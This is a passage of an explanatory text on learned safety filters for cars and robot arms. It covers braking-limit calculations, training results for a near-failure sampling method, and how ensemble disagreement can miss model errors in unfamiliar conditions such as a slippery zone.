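For the braking car, $h$ is the distance to the barrier, so the second condition means that the car's speed is zero when it touches the barrier. Calculating backwards from there with full braking of 8 m/s² gives a speed of 20 m/s at the braking point, 25 metres from the barrier. This calculation gives the true limit without anyone having to drive near it.

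The researchers applied the method to a car on an oval track, using a model with eight state variables. They moved the computed trajectories sideways by up to 10 centimetres to get both safe and unsafe samples. These samples made up 60 per cent of the training data, and the rest came from the interior of the safe set. The table compares this sampling method with uniform sampling near the boundary after 30,000 rounds of training. Overlap is the area shared by the learned safe set and a reference set, divided by their combined area.

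| Network | Failure rate, uniform | Failure rate, computed | Overlap, uniform | Overlap, computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Three layers | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The difference narrowed with longer training, so the method mainly reduces the training needed. The exact safe set was too hard to compute, so the reference set also came from a learned model, a larger network trained for longer with the same equations. The overlap therefore measures agreement with a better solution of the equations, not with a real car.

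The researchers tested the filter on a real car with a human driver. It slowed the car from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s before the turns and kept it on the track. In one turn the driver steered too little, and a simulation suggested the car would have left the track without the filter. This is good evidence that the equations were accurate enough for that car on that surface.

On another surface they might not be. If the engineers believe the car can brake at 10 m/s² when it can only brake at 8, the same calculation gives a limit of 22.4 m/s. A car that starts braking at that speed would hit the barrier at 10 m/s. The computed near-failures would all lie around the wrong limit, and adding more of them would only make the filter match that limit more precisely.

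### When the networks agree and are wrong

A learned model can make the same kind of mistake even when its networks agree. In their overview, Frauenknecht and colleagues call disagreement a stand-in for the model's true error, valid only if the networks can represent the system well enough. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, had already distinguished uncertainty about a model's parameters, which more data reduce, from the inadequacy of the model itself. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that even the best-fitting model can predict wrongly if its structure is unsuitable.

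Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, used a simulated car that sees its surroundings through images. They trained its model on 1,500 trajectories and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. One of the filters they tested was UNISafe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced this filter, which treats high disagreement among networks as a failure, much as Dyna-SAuR does. In the slippery zone, the disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The networks had all learned from the same data, in which the car never slipped, so they agreed on the wrong speed.

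Models that work from images may be especially prone to this. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that long predictions by such models drifted towards familiar situations, where the networks agree, so disagreement fell while the true error grew. When a model that works from positions and velocities was started in an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and disagreement was high. Dyna-SAuR uses this second kind of model, so its certain set is probably more trustworthy than UNISafe's. But either kind could be wrong about the slippery zone, because the networks have no data on the slipping.

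### New evidence about the world

Suppose the car's brakes overheat when it stops from more than 15 m/s, and then slow it at only 6 m/s² instead of 8. The highest speed from which it can stop in time is now about 17.3 m/s. Seven networks trained on slower approaches could all predict that the car will stop from 19 m/s with 2.4 metres to spare. The engineers could simulate a million approaches at 19 m/s, and every one would end safely. A filter trained on these simulations would fit the model better, but the engineers would have learned nothing new about the brakes.

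One real approach at 16 m/s would be more informative. The networks predict that the car will stop with 9 metres to spare, but it stops with 3.7. This near-failure shows the model's error before a crash. Dyna-SAuR's repeated rounds can produce such evidence if the certain set grows in small steps, but the method does not limit their size. If the networks' predictions agree up to 19 m/s after the first round, the first real test could be a crash.

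Cao and Bansal use this kind of surprise while the robot is running. At each step, their filter compares the state that the model predicted with the state inferred from the latest camera images. Recent errors set a radius $q$, using the same adaptive rule as ACoFi, and the filter judges the next predicted state $\hat z$ by the worst safety value within that distance:

$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\|z - \hat z\| \le q} V(z)$$

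The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. With ACoFi's own score, the car crashed. That score stayed at zero for several steps because it compares the critic with itself.

The researchers also replayed recorded movements on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato into a bin. When the model received camera images ten steps late, their filter rescued many throws that would have missed, twice as many as the best of the other filters. In a simulated task with the same type of arm, UNISafe had the fewest failures when the researchers disturbed the model, but it often treated the situation as unfamiliar and stalled. A filter that avoids every uncertain state can thus stop a robot from working even when the robot could have recovered.

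Cao and Bansal's correction can make the filter stricter than the model alone would, but never more permissive. The predicted state is always among those the filter considers, so $\bar V$ can never be higher than the original value $V(\hat z)$. After observed errors have tightened the filter, accurate predictions can loosen it again, but only back to the model's original boundary.

In image-based models, some of the filter's caution can also come from how the model summarises camera images. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a safe and an unsafe state can have the same summary. The filter then has to treat them alike, so it can prevent the failure only by blocking the safe state too. Simulating more near-failures from these summaries can't separate the two states, so engineers would have to change what the model keeps from each image.
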